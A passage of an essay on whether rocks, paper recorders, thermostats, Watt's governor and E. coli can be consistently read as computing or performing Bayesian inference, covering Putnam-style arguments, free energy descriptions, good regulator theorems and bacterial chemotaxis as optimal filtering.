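Schweizer thinks a computational description of the brain is valuable because of what it explains. It has to trace the causes that lead from the words a person hears to the words the person says, and predict both the next brain state and the next sentence. The bucket doesn't say anything, so there is nothing to explain. Schweizer would grant that the bucket implements the program too, but he wouldn't think it mattered.

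This approach gives up the hope of settling whether an unfamiliar system has a mind by finding out which program it runs. Schweizer accepts this because he thinks that having a mind is a matter of degree and depends on many abilities. The loss is greater for people who want to use computation to decide whether machines are conscious, and they are still debating Putnam's argument. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, so being able to interpret a system as running a program gives us no reason to think it is conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that this argument defeats only theories that treat computation as a mapping and ignore the mechanism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, notes that including transitions that never happened may not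 help if we can still group physical states however we like.

### What Bayesian readings rule out

The consistency equation already covers inputs that never arrive, so Bayesian readings are harder to find than Putnam's labels. A clock, for example, moves to the same next state whether it receives +1 or −1. The reading assigns one belief to that state, so both inputs would have to change the belief in the same way, which means that neither can be evidence for anything. No input can therefore change the clock's belief about a fixed hypothesis, though someone could change it by turning the dial. So a rock with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs, but we can't consistently read it as learning which of two coins is on the table.

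Virgo and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose a machine has finitely many states, and any state can follow any other under any input. In each state, the reading must give at least one input a probability above zero. That input can lead to every state, and the equation requires the same posterior whichever state follows. Every state therefore carries the same belief, and the machine never learns anything.

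This limit is strict because even a very unlikely transition counts as possible. In their three-state machine, the first input should lead from the undecided state to certainty about the first hypothesis. Suppose that one time in a billion, a fault leads to certainty about the second hypothesis instead. For the first hypothesis, the left side of the equation is then 0.5 × 1 and the right side is 0.5 × 0, so the reading is inconsistent. Real electronic devices have faults, so the definition, applied literally, would disqualify almost every physical device, including a computer running the medical spreadsheet. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate updating, but using them would require deciding how much error to allow.

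Every machine can be consistently read as having an empty model, in which there is only one hypothesis and its probability is always 1. For example, a rock might be read as always assigning a 30% chance to the next input being +1, whatever has happened so far. This is harmless because such a reading doesn't attribute any learning to the machine. For the same reason, it is harmless that every object implements an automaton with only one state.

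Inputs to which the reading assigns probability zero cause more trouble, because the equation lets a machine move to any state after one, as with the three-state machine. This gap lets us attribute beliefs to a light switch. Pushing the switch up turns the light on, and pushing it down turns the light off. Suppose we read "on" as certainty that every push will be upward and "off" as certainty that every push will be downward. If the light is on and someone pushes up, it stays on, as the reading requires. If someone pushes down instead, an event with probability zero under the reading has occurred, so the equation allows the switch to move to any state, including "off". The reading is consistent, although it describes a believer who is always certain and completely reverses its opinion whenever it is wrong.

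Virgo and colleagues mention several ways to close the gap. One is to allow only readings on which no input is impossible. This works for the light switch, at least for beliefs about something fixed. Pushing up when the light is on changes nothing, so an upward push can't be evidence. With only two kinds of push, a downward push can't be evidence either, so "on" and "off" must carry the same belief. But this rule doesn't help with machines that remember everything.

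### The recorder

Suppose a machine's state is the list of inputs it has received. The list starts blank, and the machine adds each input to the end and never erases anything. A paper strip on which a laboratory analyser prints its results would be such a machine, and so would Searle's wall if someone scratched a long mark on it for each heads and a short mark for each tails.

Virgo and colleagues don't discuss this machine, but it follows from their definitions that the recorder has a consistent reading under any prior and any model. To see why, choose some hypotheses, a prior and a model φ. Let the interpretation map ψ assign the prior to the blank list. To every other list, let it assign the posterior that someone would get by starting from the prior and applying Bayes' rule to each entry in turn. When input s arrives, the list y becomes a longer list, y + s, and the map assigns to it

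ψ(h given y + s) = ψ(h given y) × φ(s given h) / ψ(s given y)

Multiplying both sides by ψ(s given y) gives the consistency equation. Where ψ(s given y) is zero, the equation allows any belief, so we can pick one and continue from there. The equation therefore holds for every list and every input, including those that never occur.

The same method fails for the difference counter because different histories can lead to the same state, and each state can be assigned only one belief. This problem never arises in the recorder, where different histories always lead to different states.

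Suppose the analyser has printed two plus signs for a patient. With a 1% prior, the strip is 50.3% confident that the patient is ill if the model treats the disease as fixed, and 36.8% confident if the model includes the earlier rates of recovery and infection. With a 10% prior and a fixed disease, it is 91.7% confident. The strip could also be certain that the third result will be negative, because the model can treat the whole future series of results as the hidden quantity and assign any probability to each possible series. For any later results, even ones that spell out the works of Shakespeare in binary code, there is a consistent interpretation under which the strip predicted them.

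The recorder needs even less structure than the prime tester Chalmers describes. His device needed a dial, because an implementation must have a physical state for every state of the automaton. A Bayesian reading doesn't have to use every possible belief, so the recorder needs no dial. His device also had to produce the right outputs, whereas the machines Virgo and colleagues define have no outputs. And we can't exclude the recorder by asking what would have happened with different inputs, because it would have recorded those too.

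An ordinary rock probably doesn't record its history. It warms in the sun and cools at night, and by morning its random vibrations could be the same whether the day was sunny or cloudy. The trick works only on something that keeps a distinct and lasting trace of each history, as notebooks, security cameras and flight recorders do. So not everything has every Bayesian reading, but anything with a perfect memory does.

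The strip also shows that a consistent reading requires little. Once we have chosen a prior and a model, the strip's state determines the posterior. But unlike the spreadsheet, the strip doesn't contain the posterior, and the posterior doesn't affect what happens to the strip. The next plus sign appears in the same way whether the patient's probability of disease was 50.3% or 91.7%.

### Must the map be simple?

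In the recorder, all the calculating happens in the interpretation map, so perhaps we should accept only readings with simple maps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this idea to a waterfall. If the laws of physics are reversible, each initial state of the waterfall leads to a different final state. We can therefore label these states so that the waterfall carries out any one-to-one rule, including one we interpret as playing chess.

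Aaronson replies by asking how we would use the waterfall to choose a move. We would have to translate the chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, then translate the final state back into a move. He thinks any reasonable way of doing this would solve the chess problem by itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, and this doesn't depend on who is watching.

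Computer scientists often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating the second into the first. The translation shows nothing if the translator is powerful enough to solve the second problem by itself, so they use a translator that is too weak to do that, or that they believe is too weak. Aaronson suggests applying the same standard to claims that a waterfall and a chess program carry out equivalent computations.

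The recorder is more useful than the waterfall because its strip stores the test results, which a doctor who had forgotten them would need. But the doctor would still have to do all the updating, so the rule correctly implies that the strip contributes memory and not inference.

The rule is harder to apply to the difference counter. If we want the log odds that the coin is the 75% one, the map only has to multiply k by a constant, so the counter has done nearly all the computation. If we want a probability, the map has to calculate 3^k / (1 + 3^k), which takes more arithmetic than the counter does. Whether the same counter did most of the computation therefore depends on how we want the answer written. Aaronson acknowledges the general point that every computational problem involves a choice about how to write its inputs and outputs. For example, finding the prime factors of a number is trivial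 if the number is already written as a product of primes. He thinks we can tell which choices are reasonable, and for chess we probably can, but it is less obvious whether a belief should be written as a probability or as log odds.

Complexity theory also mainly describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. This does separate the recorder from the counter, because after 1,000 tosses the recorder's map has to go through 1,000 entries, while the counter's map still starts from one number. But after ten tosses there are only 1,024 possible lists, and someone could look up the posterior in a printed table. Aaronson discusses a similar difficulty with chess, where perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10^60 steps. That number is fixed, so growth rates don't describe it. He answers that growth rates are usually a good guide in practice.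 They are a better guide for chess than for the devices here, since updating on a few independent pieces of evidence is easy by any method.

Manheim makes a related argument in a forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (2024). We could match the first step of any program's run with the number 1, the second with 2, and so on, but the integers haven't run the program, and someone had to run it first to make the list. One commenter objected that the mapping is inert because it describes after the fact what the popcorn or the rock did, while a brain can be conscious without anyone mapping it. Manheim eventually conceded that "refuting" might be too strong, but maintained that the narrower claims about rocks and popcorn fail.

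The commenter's objection applies to Bayesian readings too. A reading can be consistent even if nobody ever calculates the beliefs its map assigns. If the strip is in a drawer, nothing is calculating the probability of disease. The claim that the map does all the calculating is about how much work someone would have to do to get from the strip to the posterior, and there is more than one way to measure that work.

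For example, we could measure the length of the instructions instead of the time it takes to follow them. Another commenter on the post suggested a test of this kind for a sandstorm that supposedly matches the activity of someone's brain. The test compares the shortest program that prints a record of the brain activity with the shortest program that does so using a record of the sandstorm. The second program probably couldn't be much shorter, so the sandstorm fails. But the recorder passes easily, because its map is very simple by this measure. A program with access to the strip needs only a few lines to print every posterior, while a program without it has to contain the test results.

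Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have the same difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion even for definitions that require the right causal relations. In practice, most researchers allow only linear maps, which multiply each number in the network's state by a constant and add up the results. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

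Allowing only linear maps would rule out many interpretations of the recorder, but not the one used to decide between the 75% coin and the 25% coin. If we write the record as a list of +1s and −1s, the log odds are the sum of the entries times log 3. This map is linear, so the restriction would allow it even though no part of the recorder adds up the entries.

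## A thermostat and a steam-engine governor

Unlike the recorder, which stores every result and uses none of them, a thermostat stores almost nothing but turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. Biehl and Virgo require an agent to have a goal as well as beliefs, and it is easier to attribute a goal to a thermostat than to a spreadsheet or a counter. People have also argued for decades about whether anything so simple can have beliefs.

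### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), John Searle called the claim that a thermostat has beliefs his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers.

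McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat, but he wrote that nobody needs to do so to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people. His thermostat has no opinion about whether the heating is on and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language. He thought that ascribing a belief to a machine was legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine.

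He thought this could be useful even for a program whose code we have in full. We usually can't observe the program's current state directly, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. A programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then read only enough of the code to find out how the program stores that belief and what caused it.

These reasons hardly apply to a thermostat, but McCarthy found a small benefit even there. The same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways. He also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after its wires to the furnace are cut, since this might help whoever has to fix it. His own house was a less encouraging example. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat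 mistakenly believed that the water was. The cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

McCarthy also proposed criteria for ascribing beliefs. The beliefs should change sensibly in response to observations, be mostly consistent, and make the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way to pursue its goals. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as possible, so we would ascribe none to a stone. He doubted that these criteria would allow radically different but equally good ascriptions for any system of practical interest. He compared the problem to decoding a message, which almost never has two solutions unless the message is very short.

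A thermostat, however, does so little that more than one interpretation fits, as with the counters or a very short message. McCarthy suggested another reading, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and said it was unclear which reading was better.

### Watt's governor

The other standard example, the steam-engine governor, is older. To keep a steam engine running at a steady speed, James Watt adapted a device that millers used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

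In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used this governor as a model of how a mind might work without computing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. It would then measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. In Watt's device, the arms, the valve and the engine affect one another continuously, with no separate steps. Van Gelder thought the equations describing those effects explain the device completely.

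Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, partly because engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that the explanation relies on the idea even if it doesn't use the word. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could, and understanding the governor requires seeing that the angle depends on the speed.

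Van Gelder also pointed out that the angle doesn't match the speed most of the time, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel thinks this shows only that the arms are sometimes slightly wrong. On the account he favours, something represents a condition if another part of the system uses it as a sign of that condition, however often it fails. An alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if every alarm it had ever given was false.

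Van Gelder's main argument was that the governor's arms and the engine determine each other's behaviour at every moment, and that "representation" is too simple a word for this relationship. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand for another and also change it. He seems right, since people often alter the things they are thinking about.

But Bechtel's conclusion is weaker than the claim that the governor is Bayesian. If the angle stands for a speed, it stands for a single speed, with no degree of confidence. Anyone who interprets the governor as making inferences under uncertainty has to add the uncertainty themselves.

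### The governor as a Bayesian agent

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, did exactly that. They describe the governor as minimising a quantity called variational free energy, which measures how badly a belief fits a model and an observation. Da Costa, Seth and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology*, write it as a sum:

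free energy = divergence of the belief from the true posterior + surprise at the observation

The divergence is zero when the belief equals the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and positive otherwise. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observation under the model.

In the medical example, a positive result had a probability of 9.81% under the model, so the surprise is 3.35 bits. A doctor who moves to the correct posterior of 9.2% has a free energy of 3.35 bits. One who stays at the prior of 1% has 3.44 bits, and one who jumps to 50% has 4.14. A reasoner who changes beliefs to minimise free energy therefore reaches the Bayesian posterior, or the nearest available belief if the exact one is too hard to calculate. A reasoner who can act can also change the world so that the next observation is less surprising.

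Baltieri and his co-authors treat the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms, ψ. They give it a model in which a hidden state x produces the observed angle, with some noise, and x tends to return to a target angle, ψ₀, at a rate α. If the noise follows bell curves, the free energy is, apart from a term that stays constant,

½ [π₁ (ψ − μ)² + π₂ (μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²]

μ is the agent's estimate of x, and μ′ is its estimate of how fast x is changing. The first bracket is the gap between the observed and estimated angles. The second is the gap between the estimated change and the change the model predicts. Each π is a precision, which is large when the agent expects little noise.

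The next step is to make α very large. The estimate μ then moves to the target almost immediately, whatever the arms are doing, and only the action is left to reduce the error. The agent acts in proportion to ψ − ψ₀, the distance of the arms from the target. The researchers then choose the remaining constants so that the rate of change of the action is

−sin(ψ₀) × (k / I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the angle of the arms to the engine's torque. This is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes when it is close to equilibrium. The engine obeys the same equation whether we describe it with Newton's laws or as the action of an agent minimising its prediction error.

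The agent is strange because its estimate stays at the target, so it never learns anything from the arms. In effect, it believes that the arms are where they should be and acts to make this true. Its uncertainty is also odd. To make the equations match, the researchers set the precision of its observations to k / I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. If an engineer fitted a flywheel with twice the moment of inertia, we would have to say that the agent now trusted its observations half as much, even though the arms had not changed.

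The governor's goal also differs from the factory owner's. The owner wants the engine to keep the same speed, but in these equations the governor's target angle depends on the load. A load 41% heavier can move the arms' resting position from 60 degrees to 45, and the engine then runs about 16% slower. The researchers also remark that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

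They conclude that it is a mistake to look for the model inside the governor. The noise terms describe an observer's uncertainty, and no part of the device corresponds to them. By the same method, one could say that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and applies the force that Coulomb's law requires. They suggest that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, in which case describing a brain this way would tell us little about how it works. They still consider the mathematics useful for connecting results in control theory, psychology and physics.

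The governor shows that a device can have a Bayesian description without containing anything that does the inferring. This one example can't show that the description fits virtually everything, because the derivation covers a device with negative feedback, close to equilibrium, and depends on constants that the researchers chose to produce the right answer.

### Boundaries

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is much more general. It concerns any system with a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, that separates its inside from its outside. In a simple thermostat, for example, the room's temperature bends a metal strip, and the strip moves a switch. Once we know the strip's position, we learn nothing more about the switch from the room's temperature, so the strip is the switch's Markov blanket. According to the principle, if a system keeps such a boundary and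 tends to stay within a characteristic range of states, then under some further technical conditions we can describe it as if its inner states encoded beliefs about the outer ones and updated them by approximate Bayesian inference. Da Costa and his co-authors allow the system to be a whole brain, a brain region, or a single neuron.

Bruineberg and co-authors objected in 2022 that a boundary in a statistical model is not necessarily a boundary in the world. For example, if we know which versions of a gene both parents carry, also knowing the grandparents' versions doesn't help us predict the child's. The parents are therefore the child's Markov blanket in a model of three generations, but they are not a physical boundary around the child. Which blankets we find also depends on which variables we include in the model. In their paper on the governor, Baltieri and colleagues had already criticised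 debates that use the location of Markov blankets to decide where the mind ends.

One response is to accept this for simple devices but deny it for brains. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg's paper, agrees that the governor doesn't have a model of its environment and is a model only from an observer's point of view. A brain would have a model if it produced predictions and used the errors to correct them. The commentary adds that we can be justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions that we wouldn't otherwise have made.

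Defenders can also make a weaker claim. Da Costa and colleagues say only that internal states can often be described as encoding beliefs, by which they mean probability distributions. They separately assume that what someone experiences is a function of these beliefs, and derive predictions that could test this assumption. This version largely avoids the objection because it doesn't take the boundary to show where a mind is, but it also can't establish that a system has a mind.

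### Good regulators

An older argument holds that anything that controls its surroundings must contain a model of them. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, but their proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a result that covers every good regulator, but it uses a different definition of "model".

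The theorem uses possibilistic beliefs, which list the situations that could be true without giving them probabilities. For example, suppose a room warms by one degree each minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree each minute when it is off. A thermostat set to 21°C reads the temperature after each minute. It switches the heating off at 22 or above, switches it on at 20 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. We want the room to stay between 19 and 25.

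With the heating on, the room warms from 20 to 21 and then to 22, where the heating goes off. The room then cools to 21 and then to 20, where the heating comes on again. So the heating is on only at 20 or 21, and off only at 21 or 22. We can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 when the heating is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. While the heating is on, the thermostat should expect 21 or 22 after another minute. If the reading is then 22, the heating goes off, and the thermostat's new belief is "21 or 22". This is vaguer than the reading justifies, but the theorem lets a reasoner forget things, unlike the consistency equation for the counters.

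The same method works for any set of combined states of the regulator and its environment that lies within the acceptable range and that the system never leaves once it enters. Any such set provably gives a consistent series of beliefs. But there may be many such sets, each giving different beliefs. For the thermostat, the largest one also includes temperatures that the room would pass through only if it started there.

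| State of the heating | Belief from the repeating cycle | Belief from the largest set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 20 or 21 | Anything from 19 to 24 |
| Off | 21 or 22 | Anything from 20 to 25 |

These beliefs also differ from the ones McCarthy attributes to a thermostat. The theorem requires every belief to imply that the goal is being met, so this thermostat never believes that the room is too cold, whereas McCarthy's turns on the heating because it believes exactly that. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 while the heating is on, the thermostat still believes, on either interpretation in the table, that the room is at least 19. It considered the next thermometer reading impossible, so the definition doesn't limit what it believes next. It keeps heating and the room recovers, but its beliefs don't explain this recovery, which is the main reason for having a thermostat.

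The theorem assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. The paper says that extending it to chance events is not obvious, and acknowledges that some of the models the theorem provides are trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, so the theorem applies to it, but it has only one state and its belief never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and most regulators fall somewhere in between.

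Engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, whose assumptions are set out in a 2025 paper by Baltieri, Biehl, Virgo and colleagues. It assumes that the controller can observe the whole system it controls, and that from any starting point everything eventually reaches the target states and stays there. It also assumes that, once this happens, the controller runs without responding to what it observes, and each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. Under these conditions the controller behaves as a simplified copy of its environment, and we can interpret it as tracking that environment by possibilistic Bayesian filtering.

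Our thermostat doesn't qualify, because it needs the thermometer's reading to switch at the right time. A timer that turns a street lamp on at dusk and off at dawn is closer. Once someone has set it correctly, it keeps pace with the sun without sensing daylight. A clock can't learn anything about a fixed hypothesis, but it can follow a hidden state that changes predictably. This inference is very limited, since the timer predicts but never updates on evidence. The researchers acknowledge this, and they find the assumption that everything matches the environment one to one hard to justify in practice.

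In both papers, if a regulator succeeds, we can always attribute beliefs to it, but we have to decide which ones. The good regulator paper leaves this to the observer, who chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and how it is supposed to pursue that goal. The paper also considers ways to remove the observer, such as comparing every possible interpretation or giving priority to goals that keep an organism alive. The second would suit a bacterium better than a thermostat, because nobody expects a thermostat to keep itself in existence.

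### When we already know the mechanism

We know how a governor works, so we can ask what we gain by attributing beliefs to it. McCarthy and van Gelder disagreed about machines and minds, but both thought that such a description has to be useful. The same requirement appears in the 2022 commentary, in the form of a call for new predictions.

By that standard, attributing beliefs to the governor adds nothing to our knowledge of it. The researchers chose the constants to reproduce the engine's equation, so the belief description can't predict anything that the equation doesn't. We have to work out the effect of a heavier flywheel from the mechanics and then adjust the agent's precision to match. The description may still help someone compare a governor with other controllers, but that benefit comes from the shared mathematics and doesn't require us to decide that any of them believes anything.

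The beliefs McCarthy attributes to thermostats do slightly better, because they apply to thermostats we haven't taken apart. Suppose we hold a lamp close to an unfamiliar thermostat in a cold room. If we treat the thermostat as believing what its sensor indicates, we can predict that it will falsely believe the room is warm and turn the heating off. That prediction should hold whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a chip. But someone who knows only that thermostats respond to the temperature at the sensor would also predict that the heating will go off, in about as many words.

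## Bacteria

Bacteria are a better test of Bayesian descriptions than Watt's governor. Biologists are still working out parts of bacterial chemistry, and a Bayesian description of one species predicts what one of those parts should look like. Bacteria also have something at stake, since a cell that responds badly to its surroundings may starve.

### Runs and tumbles

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in fairly straight runs. Between runs it tumbles, which leaves it facing in a random direction. It cannot steer towards food, and it is too small to compare food concentrations at its two ends before random jostling by water molecules turns it around. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that the cell instead compares concentrations over time. A run lasts longer if conditions improve during it, so the cell drifts towards food even though each new direction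 is random. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

To compare concentrations over time, the cell needs sensors and a memory. The sensors are receptors in its membrane, each either active or inactive. Active receptors switch on an enzyme called CheA, which sends a chemical signal that makes a tumble more likely. When food molecules, such as the amino acid aspartate, bind to the receptors, fewer receptors are active and the cell keeps swimming.

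The memory is methylation, a chemical change to the receptors. *Nonequilibrium Enhances Adaptation Efficiency of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* describes a model in which each receptor has four sites where one enzyme can attach a methyl group and another can remove it. Methyl groups make a receptor more likely to be active. The cell adds them when activity is low and removes them when activity is high.

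When the concentration of aspartate rises and stays at its new level, receptor activity drops almost at once, and methylation then slowly returns it to its usual level. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) reports single-cell measurements in which this recovery took about seven seconds. The receptors therefore respond to changes in concentration, while the methylation level reflects what the concentration has recently been. According to *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* (Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues, 2010), this adaptation lets the cell detect chemicals over a wide range of background concentrations.

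### The cell as a filter

Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Connection between the Bacterial Chemotactic Network and Optimal Filtering*, worked out what a cell would do if it inferred its direction as well as possible. In their simplified model, the cell swims along a line at constant speed, up or down a food gradient, and tumbles sometimes reverse its direction. The food concentration grows exponentially along the line, so its logarithm changes at a steady rate during a run. The cell measures this logarithm with random noise. Inferring the direction is a Bayesian filtering problem because the direction is a hidden state that can change between measurements.

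Let Z be the probability that the cell is swimming down the gradient, given all its measurements so far. The log odds that it is swimming up are then

θ = log((1 − Z) / Z)

and over a short time the best possible filter changes them by

K × (change in measured log concentration) − R × (time elapsed) × (e^θ − e^−θ) / 2

The first term adds the new evidence. The gain, K, sets how much the evidence counts and should be large when the gradient is steep and the noise is low. With a gain of 6, a 1% rise in concentration multiplies the odds of swimming up by 1.01^6, or about 1.06. The second term pulls the log odds back towards zero, because the cell may have turned around since the older evidence came in. The best value of R is twice the rate at which tumbles reverse the cell's direction.

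In one condition that Nakamura and Kobayashi simulated, the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, which changes the concentration by about 2% per second. The gain is 6 and R is 0.2 per second. Without noise, a cell that starts at even odds and keeps swimming up will settle at a 36% probability of swimming down, where it forgets old evidence as fast as it gains new evidence. If the concentration then stops changing, the probability returns to 50%.

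Biologists already had a standard model of the receptors, which they had built to fit experiments and not to describe inference. In that model, the proportion of active receptors is

a = 1 / (1 + e^f)

where f is the difference in free energy between a receptor's active and inactive states. It rises with the logarithm of the concentration and falls as methylation increases. Apart from the noise, these equations have the same form as the filter's, since Z = 1 / (1 + e^θ).

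| Standard model of the cell | Optimal filter |
|---|---|
| Receptor activity | Probability that the cell is swimming down |
| Free energy difference | Log odds that the cell is swimming up |
| Methylation level | Prediction term, which discounts old evidence |
| Cooperativity, or how strongly receptors act together | Gain |

The match helps explain the cell's behavior. High activity corresponds to a high probability of swimming the wrong way, which is a good reason to tumble. Activity then returns slowly to normal, as a filter's output should when its evidence goes out of date.

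On this interpretation, the cell also does more than the paper strip that records test results, because a single physical quantity in the cell rises and falls with the posterior, and the motors respond to that quantity.

The interpretation also allows the cell to be wrong. Mattingly and colleagues stuck cells to glass and changed the concentration of aspartate around them. When the concentration rose, receptor activity fell, as it would in a cell swimming up a gradient. We could say that the stuck cells falsely "believed" they were swimming up a gradient. But we could also take the activity to be the probability that conditions are getting worse, in which case the cells made no mistake. The chemistry is the same on both readings, and evolutionary history probably can't settle which is right, since for swimming cells, moving up a gradient and improving conditions almost always occur together.

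### How well the filter fits

In the standard model, methylation slows as activity rises and eventually reverses, but the model doesn't specify the exact relationship. The filter theory predicts a curve that slopes gently around 50% activity and drops sharply near 100%. Other researchers had already measured this curve in living cells, and Nakamura and Kobayashi found that their prediction matched it well after they adjusted two numbers. Simple models of the enzymes produce the sharp drop only with a further assumption about how the cell regulates the enzyme that removes methyl groups.

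This is better evidence than we had for the governor, because the theory could have predicted the wrong shape, and adjusting two numbers might not have corrected it. But it is still only one curve, and the researchers had the measurements before they made the comparison.

The first adjusted number is needed because receptor activity in a resting cell is about 32%, while the filter's probability should return to 50%. Nakamura and Kobayashi therefore treat the activity as a skewed version of the probability. We recover the probability by multiplying the odds by about 2.1, so an activity of 50% means a 68% probability of swimming down. Without the skew, the same activity would mean a probability of 50%. The filter's equations have the same form as the standard model's either way, so, as with the tally counter, we can't work out the exact belief from the state of the mechanism alone.

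The other number sets R, the rate at which the cell forgets. The fit gives about 0.026 per second, but Nakamura and Kobayashi estimate from how often cells tumble that the best value is between about 0.3 and 1. With the fitted value, a cell would take 27 seconds to lose half of its lean towards one direction, compared with about two seconds at most in the estimated best range. A cell with such a long memory would keep relying on evidence from before its last few turns.

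They offer three possible explanations:

- Cells may tumble less often in the wild than in the liquids that most laboratories use, as they do when researchers add long-chain molecules to the liquid. The best forgetting rate would then be lower.
- The fitted rate may be too low, because it depends on an uncertain estimate of how strongly receptors act together. They used a cooperativity of 6, but other estimates are 15 to 20, which would raise the rate to between 0.07 and 0.09. Measurements that don't rely on this estimate give 0.08 to 0.11.
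- Evolution may have produced the right kind of network without getting every number right. No single gain could be best everywhere, since the best gain depends on the gradient and the noise.

The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Mattingly and colleagues measured a recovery time of about seven seconds, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.14 per second. This is five times the fitted rate but still less than half of the lowest optimal rate.

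In support of the third, Nakamura and Kobayashi simulated filters with the wrong gain. A filter with a fixed gain still did better whenever the signal became clearer, and a low gain worked moderately well in most conditions. They acknowledge that their theory leaves out the effect of sensing on movement. They assume that the cell reverses direction at a constant rate, but chemotaxis works only because the cell tumbles less when conditions are improving. They think this omission matters little in weak gradients but could matter in strong ones.

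The results support the claim that the network has the form of an optimal filter for a simplified problem, though at least one of its settings looks far from optimal. This claim is narrower than the University of Tokyo's announcement, which said the work had shown the bacterial system to be "indeed optimal".

### Noise inside the cell

Researchers have also studied how much a cell could learn about its surroundings. Food molecules reach its receptors at random, so even a cell that counted them perfectly would be uncertain about their concentration. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated the limit this sets on the accuracy of any sensor the size of a bacterium, and argued that bacteria come close to it.

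By Mattingly and colleagues' figures, about 120,000 aspartate molecules reach a cell's receptors each second when the concentration is one micromolar. That count varies randomly by about 350. If the concentration rises by 5% per millimetre and the cell swims straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres per second, the count rises by only about 120 each second. An ideal cell would therefore often be unsure of its direction after one second.

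Actual cells do much worse. Mattingly and colleagues compared how accurately one could infer the change in concentration from the arriving molecules and from the activity of CheA inside the cell. In shallow gradients, the activity carried only about 1% of the available information. This rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, where the concentration increases by roughly half every millimetre. The rise was mainly because even a poor sensor can easily detect a steep gradient. They estimated that cells at the 95th percentile are only about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell. The main problem is that the cell's own signalling adds far more noise than the arrival of molecules does.

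They argue that Berg and Purcell wrongly assumed that a cell has to detect its direction within a single run. A cell that is right only slightly more often than not will still make progress over many runs. In their simulations, cells climbed a gradient in which the signal-to-noise ratio was about a thirty-fifth of the minimum Berg and Purcell's argument required.

Another group had estimated that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about 6 of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues reply that this estimate assumed an ideal cell that could average its measurements over only 0.1 seconds. If the ideal cell can average over 0.45 seconds, about as long as the signal lasts, the gap becomes about 90 times larger. So whether a bacterium looks nearly optimal can depend on how long we let the ideal cell average its measurements.

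These results don't contradict Nakamura and Kobayashi's, because a filter can make the best possible use of bad data. Their theory takes the amount of noise as given, and they say that some of it could come from methylation. The cell may be reasoning well from a poor signal if we count its internal noise as part of its evidence, but if we count that noise as part of its reasoning, the cell is wasting about 99% of the information available from its surroundings. The mathematics of filtering does not determine where the evidence stops and the reasoning starts.

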